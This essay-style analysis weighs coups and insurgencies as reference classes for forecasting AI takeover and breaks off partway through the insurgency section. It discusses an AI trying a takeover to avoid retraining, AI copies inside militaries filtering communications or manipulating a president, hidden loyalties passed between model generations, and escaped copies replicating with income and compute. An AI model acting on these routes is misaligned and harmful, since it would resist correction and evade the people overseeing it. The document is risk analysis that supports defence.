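# Choosing a reference class for AI takeover: coups, insurgencies, conquests, companies and invasive species

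## Reference classes, base rates and the takeover question

In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain lasting control over human affairs, against the wishes of the people they should be serving. This has never happened, so people who want to know how likely it is, or how it would unfold, draw on other kinds of events, such as coups, insurgencies, colonial conquests, corporate takeovers and the spread of invasive species. AI has a different role in each comparison, and each kind of event has its own record of successes and failures, so an estimate can depend heavily on which one comes to mind. Philosophers of probability have known about this general problem since the nineteenth century.

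### Base rates and the outside view

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone groups with a new case to estimate its outcome. The base rate is the share of those past cases that had the outcome in question.

In *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006), Flyvbjerg recounts a story that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman used to tell about ignoring a base rate. Kahneman was on a team of academics and teachers writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how many months the work would take, and the guesses ran from 18 to 30. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. He recalled that about 40 per cent had given up, and he could think of none among the rest that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished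 eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of information about a project. Case data describe the project itself, including its members, plan and obstacles, while base-rate data describe how similar projects turned out. Planners dwell on case data and neglect the base rate, so they tend to underestimate time and cost, which is known as the planning fallacy. This happens partly because small risks add up. A plan runs to time only if nothing goes wrong, and if ten independent mishaps each have a one-in-ten chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Someone who considers the mishaps one at a time and finds each unlikely will miss this.

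Reference class forecasting turns the lesson into a procedure. In Flyvbjerg's version the forecaster picks a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, then works out how outcomes in that class were distributed, then places the new project in the distribution. Kahneman and Tversky had added a correction for the forecaster's own judgement:

estimate = class average + r × (own guess − class average)

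Here r runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well similar guesses have predicted outcomes before. Suppose the curriculum team had taken eight years as the class average, two years as its own guess and 0.25 for r. The corrected estimate would be 8 + 0.25 × (2 − 8), or 6.5 years. If guesses have no predictive value, r is 0 and the class average is the best estimate available.

The method works best when there are many similar cases. Flyvbjerg's database of transport projects shows average cost overruns of 44.7 per cent for rail, 33.8 per cent for bridges and tunnels and 20.4 per cent for roads. In 2004 the British government decided to use the method when appraising large transport schemes. Flyvbjerg concedes that a forecast based on precedent can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that the right class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky thought some problems were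 essentially unique, such as forecasting in the 1970s the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000. They wrote that in such cases the expert has only information about the case itself.

AI takeover looks like a candidate for that list, but the same report suggests a partial solution, which is to redefine the quantity being compared. Even when the development costs of two unrelated technologies are hard to compare, we can compare the percentages by which they went over budget. People who use coups or conquests as a reference class for AI takeover are doing something similar. There are no past cases of AI systems seizing power, but there are many of a small armed group seizing power from inside the state. However, the broader description leaves out whatever is peculiar to AI, and that may determine the outcome.

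### One event, several base rates

Suppose a city budgets 100 million pounds for a railway bridge. The final cost would be 144.7 million with Flyvbjerg's average cost overrun for rail, and 133.8 million with his average for bridges and tunnels. The bridge belongs to both classes, and both averages are correct. The reference class problem is that one event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data alone do not determine which to use.

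The English logician John Venn distinguished a mild form of the problem from a severe one. In the mild form, the classes are nested, as thirty-year-old men are within men, and men within mammals. Venn advised choosing the narrower class, because its members more closely resemble the case in question, but not narrowing so far that too few cases remain to give a stable figure. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, gave the rule its standard wording, which is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

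The rule doesn't help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Venn imagined that nine in ten English people suffer from a stay in Madeira, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from one, and asked what to advise an Englishman with tuberculosis. If 100 visitors were English and 100 had tuberculosis, with ten people in both groups, the two rates could hold whether all ten suffered or all ten benefited.

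| Visitors | Number | Harmed, if Madeira harms every English patient | Harmed, if Madeira helps every English patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, with tuberculosis | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| English, without tuberculosis | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| Other nationalities, with tuberculosis | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| All English | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| All with tuberculosis | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Both of Venn's rates hold in both columns, yet the stay harms all ten English patients in one column and none in the other. Most people would guess that tuberculosis matters more than nationality. Venn agreed, but pointed out that this guess rests on medical knowledge that the two rates do not contain. His remedy was to collect separate figures for English people with tuberculosis.

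That remedy is not available for AI takeover. A bid for power by AI systems already working inside a government would resemble a coup because it would start from the inside, a conquest if the systems were far more capable than their opponents, and a biological invasion if they could multiply. No past case belongs to all three classes, so Reichenbach's rule does not pick out a class, and anyone who chooses one anyway is relying on a view about which features of the event matter most. Some ways of making that choice are better than others, but a table of past cases can't settle it.

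Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects frequency accounts of probability and also versions of all their main rivals, including those that treat probability as a physical tendency or as a person's degree of belief. He thought the versions that escape it have too little content to guide anyone's reasoning. He then split the problem into two questions. The first is what the probability of an event really is, and he dissolved it by taking all probability to be relative to a condition. On this view, a successful takeover has a probability only given that the bid is of a particular kind. The second is which condition a person should use when making a decision, and he conceded that this question remains.

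*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem for a forecaster who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. Anyone estimating the chance of an AI takeover faces a single case, with no run of similar predictions, such as an insurer has with a million policies, over which errors could average out.

### Frequencies and mechanisms

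Many arguments from precedent are analogies and don't use base rates. In an analogy, we infer that a new case shares a further feature with a known case because the two are already alike in other ways. A list of several hundred coup attempts, including failures, is a reference class, and we can use it to calculate how often coups succeed. An account of how one garrison took a capital by seizing the radio station first is an analogy. It gives us a mechanism by which a small force can win, since control of communications can make up for small numbers.

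A critic can object to a base rate by arguing that the class is wrong or the list incomplete. To object to an analogy, the critic looks for a disanalogy, which is a difference between the cases that bears on the feature being inferred. For example, an operator might be able to switch AI systems off remotely, but nobody could do that to the soldiers in the garrison. The soldiers' uniforms also distinguish them from AI systems, but that difference is hardly a disanalogy because it doesn't bear on the inference.

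A single well-documented case can prove that something is possible, but it is very little evidence of how often it happens, and even less if the case was chosen for its outcome. Suppose 200 small groups bid for power and ten succeed. The success rate is 5 per cent, but a reader who knows only the ten famous victories will think that small groups usually win. This mistake, called selection on the outcome, is easy to make with history because chroniclers write more about winners.

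### Takeover by AI and coups with AI

The definition at the start leaves out several things that people also call takeover. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales limits the term to cases where AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. He sets aside cases where a group of humans uses AI to seize power for itself, and cases where AI gradually makes the world so complex that people can no longer steer it.

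An AI-enabled coup is a takeover by humans rather than by AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. A leader might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him, or the head of an AI company might build secret loyalties into systems that the military later deploys. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI models to behave, includes both kinds of takeover under "global takeover" and counts both among the most catastrophic outcomes.

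AI-enabled coups and AI takeover need separate treatment because the same evidence can make one seem less likely and the other more likely. An AI-enabled coup keeps its leader in power only if the AI obeys him, whereas a takeover happens because the AI disobeys. Proof that AI systems reliably follow orders would therefore be reassuring about takeover but worrying about coups, because the wrong people might give the orders.

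Some cases fall between a human coup and an AI takeover. Forethought notes that a coup leader might unknowingly rely on systems with hidden aims of their own, and that his coup might succeed for a while before those systems took power from him. In the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, the forum post that announced the report, one participant asked what to call a situation in which the human leader believes he is in charge, but the AIs keep him on for convenience and are almost certain to end up in control. If lasting control is the test, that situation is an AI takeover with a coup as one of its stages.

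Bales adds that AI systems could gain a great deal of power without disempowering humanity, and that disempowerment comes in several forms. People might be subject to illegitimate AI power, lose the capacity to build decent lives, or lose their influence over where civilisation goes. The third form is closest to lasting control over human affairs. Bales concludes that the most radical forms would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is still speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

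### Four questions for a precedent

A precedent may be evidence about whether AI systems would attempt a takeover, whether the attempt would succeed, whether the result would last, or what would stop it. Few precedents are evidence about all four questions, and much confusion comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to another.

Three of these multiply together:

P(lasting takeover) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × P(it lasts, given success)

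With invented values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the product is 0.03, or 3 per cent. Someone who quotes the 30 per cent as the risk of a lasting takeover overstates it by a factor of ten. But 30 per cent is the right figure for someone who knows that an attempt is under way and wants to know how likely it is to succeed.

Each factor requires a different kind of record. To estimate how often people attempt coups, a researcher needs a list of attempts and also of the occasions when somebody could have tried but held back. Calculating a success rate requires records of failed attempts, which leave less evidence than successful ones, especially when the plotters never got beyond talking. Measuring duration requires following the winners for years, because a junta that holds the palace for three days has succeeded by some definitions but gained nothing lasting.

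The factors are also not independent. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that the classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that the AI systems could take over the world. Without that assumption, a system deciding whether to seek power faces real trade-offs. Human plotters face them too, and many who expect to fail never try. The success rate among actual attempts is therefore probably higher than it would be if everyone with a grievance and a weapon had tried. An AI system that judged its chances badly, or had little to lose from failure, would not be filtered in the same way, so the human success rate could overstate its chances.

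What would stop a takeover is a causal question. Answering it requires comparing failed attempts with successful ones and finding a mechanism that explains the difference. An analogy can help with this even if its frequency shouldn't be applied to AI. The answers also go out of date quickly, because people act on them. Venn noticed that an insurer who published his tables would change which customers bought which policy, making the tables inaccurate. Similarly, governments that learn how coups succeed move their garrisons, and the old success rate no longer applies.

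### The common scenario

To compare the five models fairly, we need to apply each to the same case. Suppose a developer trains a highly capable AI and runs many copies of it. Some copies work for the developer, doing research, writing code and guarding its computer systems. Others work for firms that pay for access, and others for government departments, including the military. Some of these copies pursue an aim nobody intended and try to gain lasting control.

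Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system that outperforms human experts, provided each copy used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Bales describes AI systems that outnumber people, surpass them in many domains and are already part of the economy and the armed forces. He writes that such systems might be able to seize further power if they tried, at least if they could coordinate.

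The scenario leaves that condition open, along with how many copies share the unintended aim, whether they can communicate without anyone noticing, and how quickly the developer could shut them down. Each model involves different assumptions about these points.

The scenario also leaves open what counts as one trial when calculating a rate. If a thousand copies of a model each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of taking over, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. But the copies are not independent, because they share whatever flaw produced the aim, and a developer who catches one learns something about all the others. If they all succeed or fail together, the thousand copies amount to a single trial, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. Similarly, a conspiracy of officers is normally one trial, however many officers join it.

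## Takeover as a coup

In a coup, people who already work for the state turn part of it against its leader. Powell and Thyne (2011), who compiled a widely used list of coups, count any member of the state's elite, military or civilian, as a possible plotter, but exclude rebels who fight from outside the state. AI systems that already worked inside ministries and armies would start from much the same position as the plotters.

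Coup plotters rarely try to defeat the whole army. In August 2026 soldiers in Niger attacked the presidential palace, the national television station and an airbase, according to Janes' *Attempted coup in Niger very likely expands division between army and government* (2026). Capturing all three would still have left other units able to fight back. A theory of coups has to explain why the rest of the army so often doesn't fight back.

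### Why officers join a coup they dislike

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is a coordination game. In such a game, everyone has a reason to do what the others are doing, so everyone acts on a guess about the others, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains. Singh rejects the views that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. He spent 300 hours interviewing participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana and analysed coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000, as he recounts in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016).

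Suppose two commanders must each choose a side without consulting the other. One is loyal to the government and the other would like to see it fall, but both would rather end up on the same side than fight each other. With invented payoffs, their situation looks like this:

| | Disaffected commander backs the government | Disaffected commander backs the plotters |
|---|---|---|
| **Loyal commander backs the government** | Loyal 3, disaffected 2 | Both 0 |
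| **Loyal commander backs the plotters** | Both 0 | Loyal 2, disaffected 3 |

Let q be the probability the loyal commander assigns to the other commander backing the plotters. Backing the plotters is then worth 2q to him, and backing the government is worth 3(1 − q), so he joins the coup if q exceeds 0.6. The same reasoning gives the disaffected commander a threshold of 0.4. If each thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the other will join, both join, even though one is loyal to the government. If each puts the chance at 30 per cent, neither joins. Their political preferences affect their choices only when they put the chance between 40 and 60 per cent.

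Plotters therefore win by changing what officers expect of each other. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), Singh's theory implies that plotters should seize the main broadcasting station and announce that they have already won and that the important commanders are with them. They shouldn't use airtime to argue that their cause is just. The announcement may be a bluff, but it comes true if enough officers believe it. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook.

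The theory also explains why coups usually kill few people. Singh's interviewees said that officers don't want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause or fire on their own army. And it accounts for the Soviet coup of August 1991, which failed even though the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin. In Singh's telling, Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were decrepit and that their troops were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that anyone would obey them and called off their attack on the parliament.

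A coup's chance of success depends heavily on its leaders' rank. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July* (Hale, 2018) cites Singh's finding that almost 70 per cent of coups led by generals succeed, compared with just over 40 per cent of those led by majors and colonels and under 30 per cent of those led by junior officers and enlisted men. Singh argues that generals do better because they have the connections and authority to control what other officers hear. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) sorted coups from 1950 to 2017 by whether the leaders belonged to the political elite, whatever their rank. Insiders succeeded in 76.4 per cent of attempts and outsiders in 29 per cent.

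Critics think Singh attributes too much to expectations alone. Orbach points out that seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that his data begin in 1950, which leaves out some instructive earlier failures. In Japan in 1936, for example, rebel officers held much of central Tokyo and had sympathisers among the generals until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. Almost no officer could defy a ruler he believed divine, so ideology decided what people expected of each other. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz questions Singh's use of a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana as support, in which loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters even though the plotters controlled the messages.

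Singh's readers disagree about Turkey's failed coup of July 2016. The plotters seized a television station and broadcast to the nation, as Singh would have advised, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that Singh overrates broadcasting and underrates civilians. Bangkok Post's *Turkey unlikely victim of unlikely coup* defends the theory by arguing that the plotters skipped steps, which for Singh include a massive show of force and public backing from senior figures. That may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if any failure can be blamed on poor execution. The safest conclusion is that expectations matter a great deal and that nobody can set them at will.

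### How often coups succeed

About half of the 491 coup attempts since 1950 succeeded, according to the version of Powell and Thyne's data that *Coups and regimes* uses. Powell and Thyne last updated the data on 29 August 2026, to add the attempt in Niger, and warned that substantial revisions would follow within weeks.

That figure depends on what counts as a trial. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses a broader definition, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies since 1945. Plotters succeeded in 54 per cent of attempts, or 41 per cent if conspiracies count as failures. Success rates also vary widely between countries. In *Coups and regimes*, nine of Haiti's 13 attempts succeeded and none of Venezuela's 13 did.

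A deeper problem is that plotters choose when to strike. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that the success rate therefore measures the plotters' own balance of risk and reward, and reveals little about how weak their targets are. A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose a plotter would gain G from success and lose L from failure. Striking is worthwhile once the chance of success, p, satisfies

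pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (G + L)

If G and L are equal, the threshold is one half. Plotters who strike as soon as their chance of success reaches it will succeed about half the time, whether the government is strong or weak, but a strong government will face fewer attempts. *Coups and regimes* reports about four attempts per 100 country-years since 1950, and this rate is a better guide than the success rate to how exposed governments are.

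An AI system might have a very different threshold for attempting a takeover. If its developer were about to retrain it and erase its aim, it would have little to lose by trying. If its loss from failure, L, were a ninth of its gain from success, G, it would try at a 10 per cent chance of success. A system that expected its position to improve every month would have reason to wait until it was nearly certain to win. Neither would succeed half the time, so the success rate of coups shouldn't be used directly in an estimate of AI takeover.

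### An AI on the inside

Coups are a better guide to how an AI takeover might happen than to how likely one is. In the common scenario, copies of the AI already work inside the government and the military. Like plotting officers, they have passwords, access and a plausible reason to be where they are. They might also need few resources. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

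It is less clear what rank such an AI would hold. A copy that answers routine queries has no authority over anyone and resembles a corporal. A copy that drafts a general's orders, filters his reports and runs his communications has no formal authority either, but it controls what other people hear, which is the advantage that Singh attributes to generals. The success rate for human plotters is under 30 per cent if the corporal is the closer comparison and almost 70 per cent if the general is, so the choice of reference class matters even among copies of a single model.

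The coup model also assumes that bystanders would accept the result. A colonel who joins the winning side expects to have a job, a pension and an army afterwards. Capozza argues that officers won't join a junta they fear too much, and few officers would knowingly stand aside for an AI that had no further use for them. In the table of payoffs, ending up on the same side as the AI would no longer be worth 2 to the loyal commander, and might be worth less than fighting. An AI that relied on people standing aside would therefore have to hide what it was doing, or act through a human whom officers were used to obeying.

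Human plotters risk their lives each time they sound out a colleague. In an AI takeover, some bystanders could be copies of the same AI, and copies with the same unintended aim might be able to predict one another's choices without exchanging a message. That would remove much of the uncertainty that Singh describes. But a copy would also need to know which of the others shared the aim, and a developer could make that hard to find out by planting false invitations to conspire.

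### Speed, warning and divided command

Coups are quick because plotters need to finish before their opponents can organise. Defence in Depth's *How do Military Coups Fail?* (2016) says that plotters aim to leave the rest of the armed forces with a choice between futile resistance and acquiescence. In Turkey's successful coup of 1960, the conspirators took Ankara's strategic points in the early hours and announced their victory on the radio at 4.36 a.m. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* reports that soldiers in Benin declared on television in December 2025 that they had taken power, and that the government regained full control within a day. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) advises American officials that reversing a coup often requires quick and decisive action.

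AI systems would speed up some of this. Forethought expects that a sufficiently advanced system could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. But faster planning helps less when people still have to be convinced, because a colonel takes as long as ever to hear the news and decide. The danger is greatest where AI systems control weapons or networks directly and no colonel has to agree. Defenders of such systems would need to settle in advance who may shut them down and how, because they might have less than a day to discuss it.

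Researchers are better at predicting where coups will happen than when. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* identifies military influence in government as the strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next variable. Predicted risk is about ten percentage points higher in countries that have had a coup in the past five years. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP 2026) similarly separates deep structural causes from the immediate triggers of a crisis. Turkey's coup attempt of July 2016 still surprised most observers of the country, because conspirators hide their plans. If AI takeover resembles a coup, the most useful warning sign would be how much of the government already depends on AI systems, and the plot itself could easily go undetected.

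Rulers have long protected themselves against coups by dividing their forces. Hale describes how governments in the Middle East split their militaries into mutually suspicious parts and built up paramilitaries to balance the regular army. Forethought similarly recommends that governments buy military AI systems from several suppliers, and that no single person direct enough of them to stage a coup.

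That defence works against AI takeover only if the suppliers' systems don't share the same flaw. Suppose an army uses systems from three suppliers, each with a 10 per cent chance of a hidden aim. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three systems have one is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. If the flaws all come from the same training methods and always occur together, the chance is still 10 per cent. Dividing the work among independent systems also makes it more likely that at least one has a hidden aim. With three systems, that chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. So no supplier's system should be able to win alone, which is hard to ensure if a few battalions can be enough. The Turkish case also suggests an easier precaution, which is to give leaders a way to reach the public and the army that doesn't run through the systems they are worried about.

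### Coups in arguments about AI

The report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for Forethought is the fullest use of the coup model, although its main subject is human plotters with AI help. It warns of AI systems that are openly or secretly loyal to one leader, and of a few people gaining exclusive access to powerful AI. Secret loyalties bear most directly on AI takeover because they can spread. In one of the report's scenarios, a chief executive's AI workforce builds secret loyalties into the next generation of systems, and each generation passes them to its successor until they reach the military. A system with an unintended aim could pass on that aim by the same route, so the audits that Forethought recommends for hidden loyalties could also catch some hidden aims.

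In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) matches each of six catastrophic risks with a historical precedent, and chooses Chile in 1973 for sudden AI takeover. On 11 September 1973 the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende, ending 46 years of democratic rule and beginning 17 years of dictatorship. Six months earlier, Allende's coalition had won 44 per cent of the congressional vote, up from 36 per cent in 1970. Chin takes the coup to show that an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful group with other objectives, and that this is hard to prevent or reverse. He concedes that humans carried out the coup, but thinks a sufficiently autonomous AI could one day organise something similar remotely.

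Chile shows that this can happen, and that winning an election may not protect a leader. But it is a single case, and Chin chose it because the plotters won. It also fits poorly with his account of sudden takeover, in which a superintelligent AI makes biological weapons, builds drones and drives humanity extinct, because Chile's generals needed a living population and a working state. Chile is evidence for a slower and more political kind of takeover, so it gives someone who found Chin's scenario implausible no reason to change their mind.

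A 2026 memo on executive power describes that political kind. It mainly argues that discussions of rogue AI focus too much on exotic weapons and too little on how much power the American president and the Chinese general secretary already hold. Building a rival power base is slow and conspicuous, whereas an AI that persuaded or manipulated the president would immediately gain control of the whole security apparatus, whose members are already used to obeying the president. From outside, a president under an AI's influence might look like any president gathering power in a crisis. The memo compares this kind of influence to the way foreign conquerors have ruled through local leaders.

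This route solves the problem of bystanders, because officers would be taking orders from the leader they already obey. It resembles a self-coup, in which a sitting leader takes more power than the law allows. Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup requires an attempt to unseat the executive, so their success rate of about one half doesn't cover this route. The route also depends on an AI winning and keeping a leader's trust while rival advisers, human and artificial, compete for it, and we can't estimate from the history of coups how hard that would be.

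### Are stable democracies safe?

Coups have been rare in stable, wealthy democracies, which include some of the countries that lead in AI. If the reference class is limited to such democracies, the base rate looks reassuringly low. The memo on executive power makes three objections.

One objection is that military coups are the wrong event to count, because modern leaders more often take power by quasi-legal and popular means. The memo's examples are Hitler, Putin, Orbán and Erdoğan. Another is that there are few independent cases. Democracies in the same decade share technology and ideas, so fifty peaceful countries amount to fewer than fifty separate tests. It is also easy to exclude inconvenient cases after the fact, by deciding that Weimar Germany wasn't democratic enough or that Chile before 1973 wasn't stable enough. The last objection is that rapid AI progress would weaken the restraints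 on leaders, because elections and court cases take months or years, and a leader who expects to be beyond their reach by then has less reason to fear them.

If an event hasn't happened in n independent years, the highest annual risk consistent with that record, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is roughly 3/n. A thousand independent coup-free years in stable democracies would put this upper limit at 0.3 per cent a year. If the democracies are so alike that their thousand years amount to only 50 independent ones, the limit rises to 6 per cent. That makes the record less reassuring, but it doesn't show that the risk is anywhere near the limit.

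Quasi-legal seizures of power belong in the count, but so do failed attempts. Estimating how often they succeed requires counting the leaders who tried and lost as well as the four famous men who succeeded. OpEdNews' *The Coup This Time* recounts how South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and the National Assembly voted the decree down. He was then impeached and arrested. The case is a reason not to be complacent, because the president of a rich democracy made the attempt, but it is also evidence that such attempts can fail quickly.

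Good Authority reported in 2016 that nearly two-thirds of the leaders whom coups had removed since 2000 led democracies. This figure can overstate the risk to a democracy, because the share of democracies that suffer coups could still be tiny. It also counts transitional democracies alongside established ones.

Whether the safety of stable democracies from coups extends to AI takeover depends on why they have been safe. If LSE's predictors are a guide, part of the reason is that their soldiers have little influence over civilian government and no recent coup to copy. These conditions protect against military coups, but they would protect against AI takeover only if AI systems also had little influence over government. In the common scenario, AI systems already work throughout it. If the predictors are applied to AI systems instead of the army, a country whose army stays out of politics could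 still score badly on influence over government, the predictor that matters most.

### After the palace falls

In their coup datasets, Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, and Albrecht and colleagues require ten days. These success rates therefore measure how often plotters gain power, but AI takeover by definition requires keeping it.

Many coup regimes don't last. Burkina Faso had two successful coups in 2022, on 23 January and 30 September, according to Index on Censorship. Syria had eight coups between 1949 and 1970. After Turkey's 1960 coup, the junta split over whether to hand power back, and it dissolved in November 1961. Esen describes Turkey as caught in a "coup trap" because the 1960 coup gave later plotters a template. Hale adds that commanders who seize power must worry about a "coup within a coup" by their own middle ranks. But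 instability isn't inevitable, since Syria's series of coups ended with a regime that divided its forces, rewarded its officers and lasted for decades.

Human juntas are fragile partly because they depend on people to collect taxes, run power stations and guard the palace, and any of these people can stop. AI systems that seized a government today would have the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree, since they would also need people to maintain their data centres. Forethought expects this dependence to shrink as AI replaces officials, soldiers and manual workers. It cites an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and could fall below $1 once factories produce them at scale. If AI systems attempted a takeover before they could replace these workers, people would have a powerful means of resistance in refusing to work. They might not have it afterwards. The fall of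 past juntas is therefore good evidence about an early attempt but weak evidence about a late one.

Rivalry among the winners might also be milder. Officers fall out because each has his own ambitions, whereas copies of one AI could share a single aim. But if some copies learned different aims, or later training changed some of them, each group would have reason to fear the others, as officers do. An AI that could keep copying itself also would not die or retire, as every human ruler eventually does. Forethought warns that even human coup leaders might use AI to pursue their goals indefinitely.

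A coup, however, captures one state, as Chile's junta did, while AI takeover means control over human affairs in general. AI systems that captured one government would still face all the others, some with advanced AI of their own. Forethought thinks very fast progress could make the leading country so dominant that a coup there would amount to control of the world, while the memo on executive power also allows for a standoff between two powers. The outcome would depend on how far ahead the captured country was, and past coups can't settle what it would be.

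## Takeover as an insurgency

Coups usually succeed or fail within a few days, while insurgents expect to be the weaker side for years and plan to survive first and win later. Insurgencies are a better reference class than coups for AI systems that have escaped their developer but are too weak to seize a government.

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage against the Machines*, define an insurgency as a long, violent struggle by people outside the state for a political aim, such as independence or the fall of the government. They studied insurgents who used guerrilla warfare, which means striking in small, mobile groups, avoiding direct battle where possible and trying to win the loyalty of some civilians.

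### How a weaker side wins

Guerrillas would lose to the army in open battle, so they disperse and hide among civilians. The army then has to work out who is an insurgent before its greater firepower is of any use. Political scientists call this the identification problem. If the army punishes bystanders by mistake, it drives them towards the insurgents. An army can therefore win almost every battle and still lose the war. Lyall and Wilson give the example of the FLN, the Algerian independence movement, which prevailed by influencing politics in France.

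Insurgents can win by outlasting a government when the government has a cheaper alternative to fighting. If it values a province at 20 billion dollars and the war costs 3 billion a year, fighting on makes sense only if it expects to win within about seven years, however much it has already spent. The insurgents therefore need to convince the government that the war will last longer than that, but they don't need to destroy its army.

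Foreign occupiers are especially vulnerable to this. For wars since 1918, Lyall and Wilson estimate that being an occupier reduces a government's chance of victory by 59 per cent. They attribute this to nationalism, but it may also be because an occupier can withdraw to its own country.

To survive for years, insurgents need a sanctuary where they can rest and organise, recruits to replace their losses, and an income to pay for food and weapons. Many depend on a foreign government for some of this. *How Insurgencies End* (2010), Connable and Libicki's study of 89 insurgencies for the research organisation RAND, found that insurgents rarely survive or succeed without a sanctuary of some kind. Among the cases with a clear winner, insurgents with a state sponsor won 67 per cent of the time. The figure was 20 per cent for those whose sponsor withdrew completely, although some sponsors may have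 withdrawn because their side was already losing.

### What the record says

Lyall and Wilson assembled 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The share that governments won fell by half or more after the First World War:

| | Before the First World War | After the First World War |
|---|---|---|
| **Great powers** | 81% | 40% |
| **Other states** | 80% | 33% |

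These figures count draws as government losses. In a draw, the government grants some of the insurgents' demands, as when Colombia let the M-19 movement become a political party in return for disarming. Suppose the government wins 40 of 100 wars, draws 25 and loses 35. Its success rate is 40 per cent if draws count as losses, 53 per cent if the researcher excludes them, and 65 per cent if they count as successes. Zhukov, who studied almost 200 insurgencies since 1804, found that even the importance of democracy as a predictor depends on how strictly one defines success.

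Some datasets also leave out wars that haven't ended. *Paths to Victory* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) covers the 71 insurgencies that began and ended after the Second World War. Lyall and Wilson left out conflicts still unresolved at the start of 2006. Those rules suit a study of who wins, but they exclude insurgents who have neither won nor lost after decades of fighting, so these lists understate how often a hunted group simply persists.

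Connable and Libicki included ongoing wars and found a median length of ten years. When governments won, the violence usually faded slowly. They also found that governments do slightly better the longer a war lasts, contrary to the popular belief that long wars favor insurgents. The relationship is weak, and it may arise because governments that are going to give up tend to do so early.

Researchers disagree about why governments began to lose more often. Lyall and Wilson blame mechanisation. Nineteenth-century armies took their food from local people and so learned who they were, whereas modern armies bring their own supplies and suffer from "information starvation". MacDonald's *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* (2013) challenges explanations based on how armies are organised or how motivated insurgents are, and looks to colonial history instead. Huth, Lichbach and Chang (2015) argue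 that rebels' material strength matters more than the usual focus on civilian loyalty suggests.

This dispute affects which success rate, if any, could apply to AI. If information explains the change, the nineteenth-century rate is the better comparison for a world in which defenders can see what is running on most large computers, and the later rate is better for a world in which they can't. If colonial politics explains the change, neither rate is very relevant to AI.

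An insurgent victory also usually falls far short of a takeover. Nationalist insurgents defeated Britain in Aden in 1967 but did not go on to rule Britain. Even an accurate success rate for insurgents would therefore greatly overestimate how often they gain lasting control over everyone else.

### Copies outside their developer's reach

To become insurgents, some of the copies in the common scenario would have to get the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) onto hardware that the developer doesn't control. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described this threat in 2024 and called it rogue replication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, divides the ability to replicate this way into earning money, acquiring computing power, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to obstacles. These correspond closely to an insurgent's need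 for income, sanctuary and recruits.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* concludes that once an AI could do all this reliably, shutting down servers would no longer work and humans could lose control permanently. The history of insurgencies suggests a less absolute conclusion, because governments have often kept insurgents weak despite failing to eliminate them.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give two conditions for persistence. Their agents differ from those in the common scenario, because a developer releases them deliberately and their goals stay fixed, but the conditions would apply to escaped copies as well. The first is that an agent's expected revenue, E[R], covers its operating costs:

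E[R] ≥ cost of running the model + tools + cloud computing + transaction fees + failed attempts

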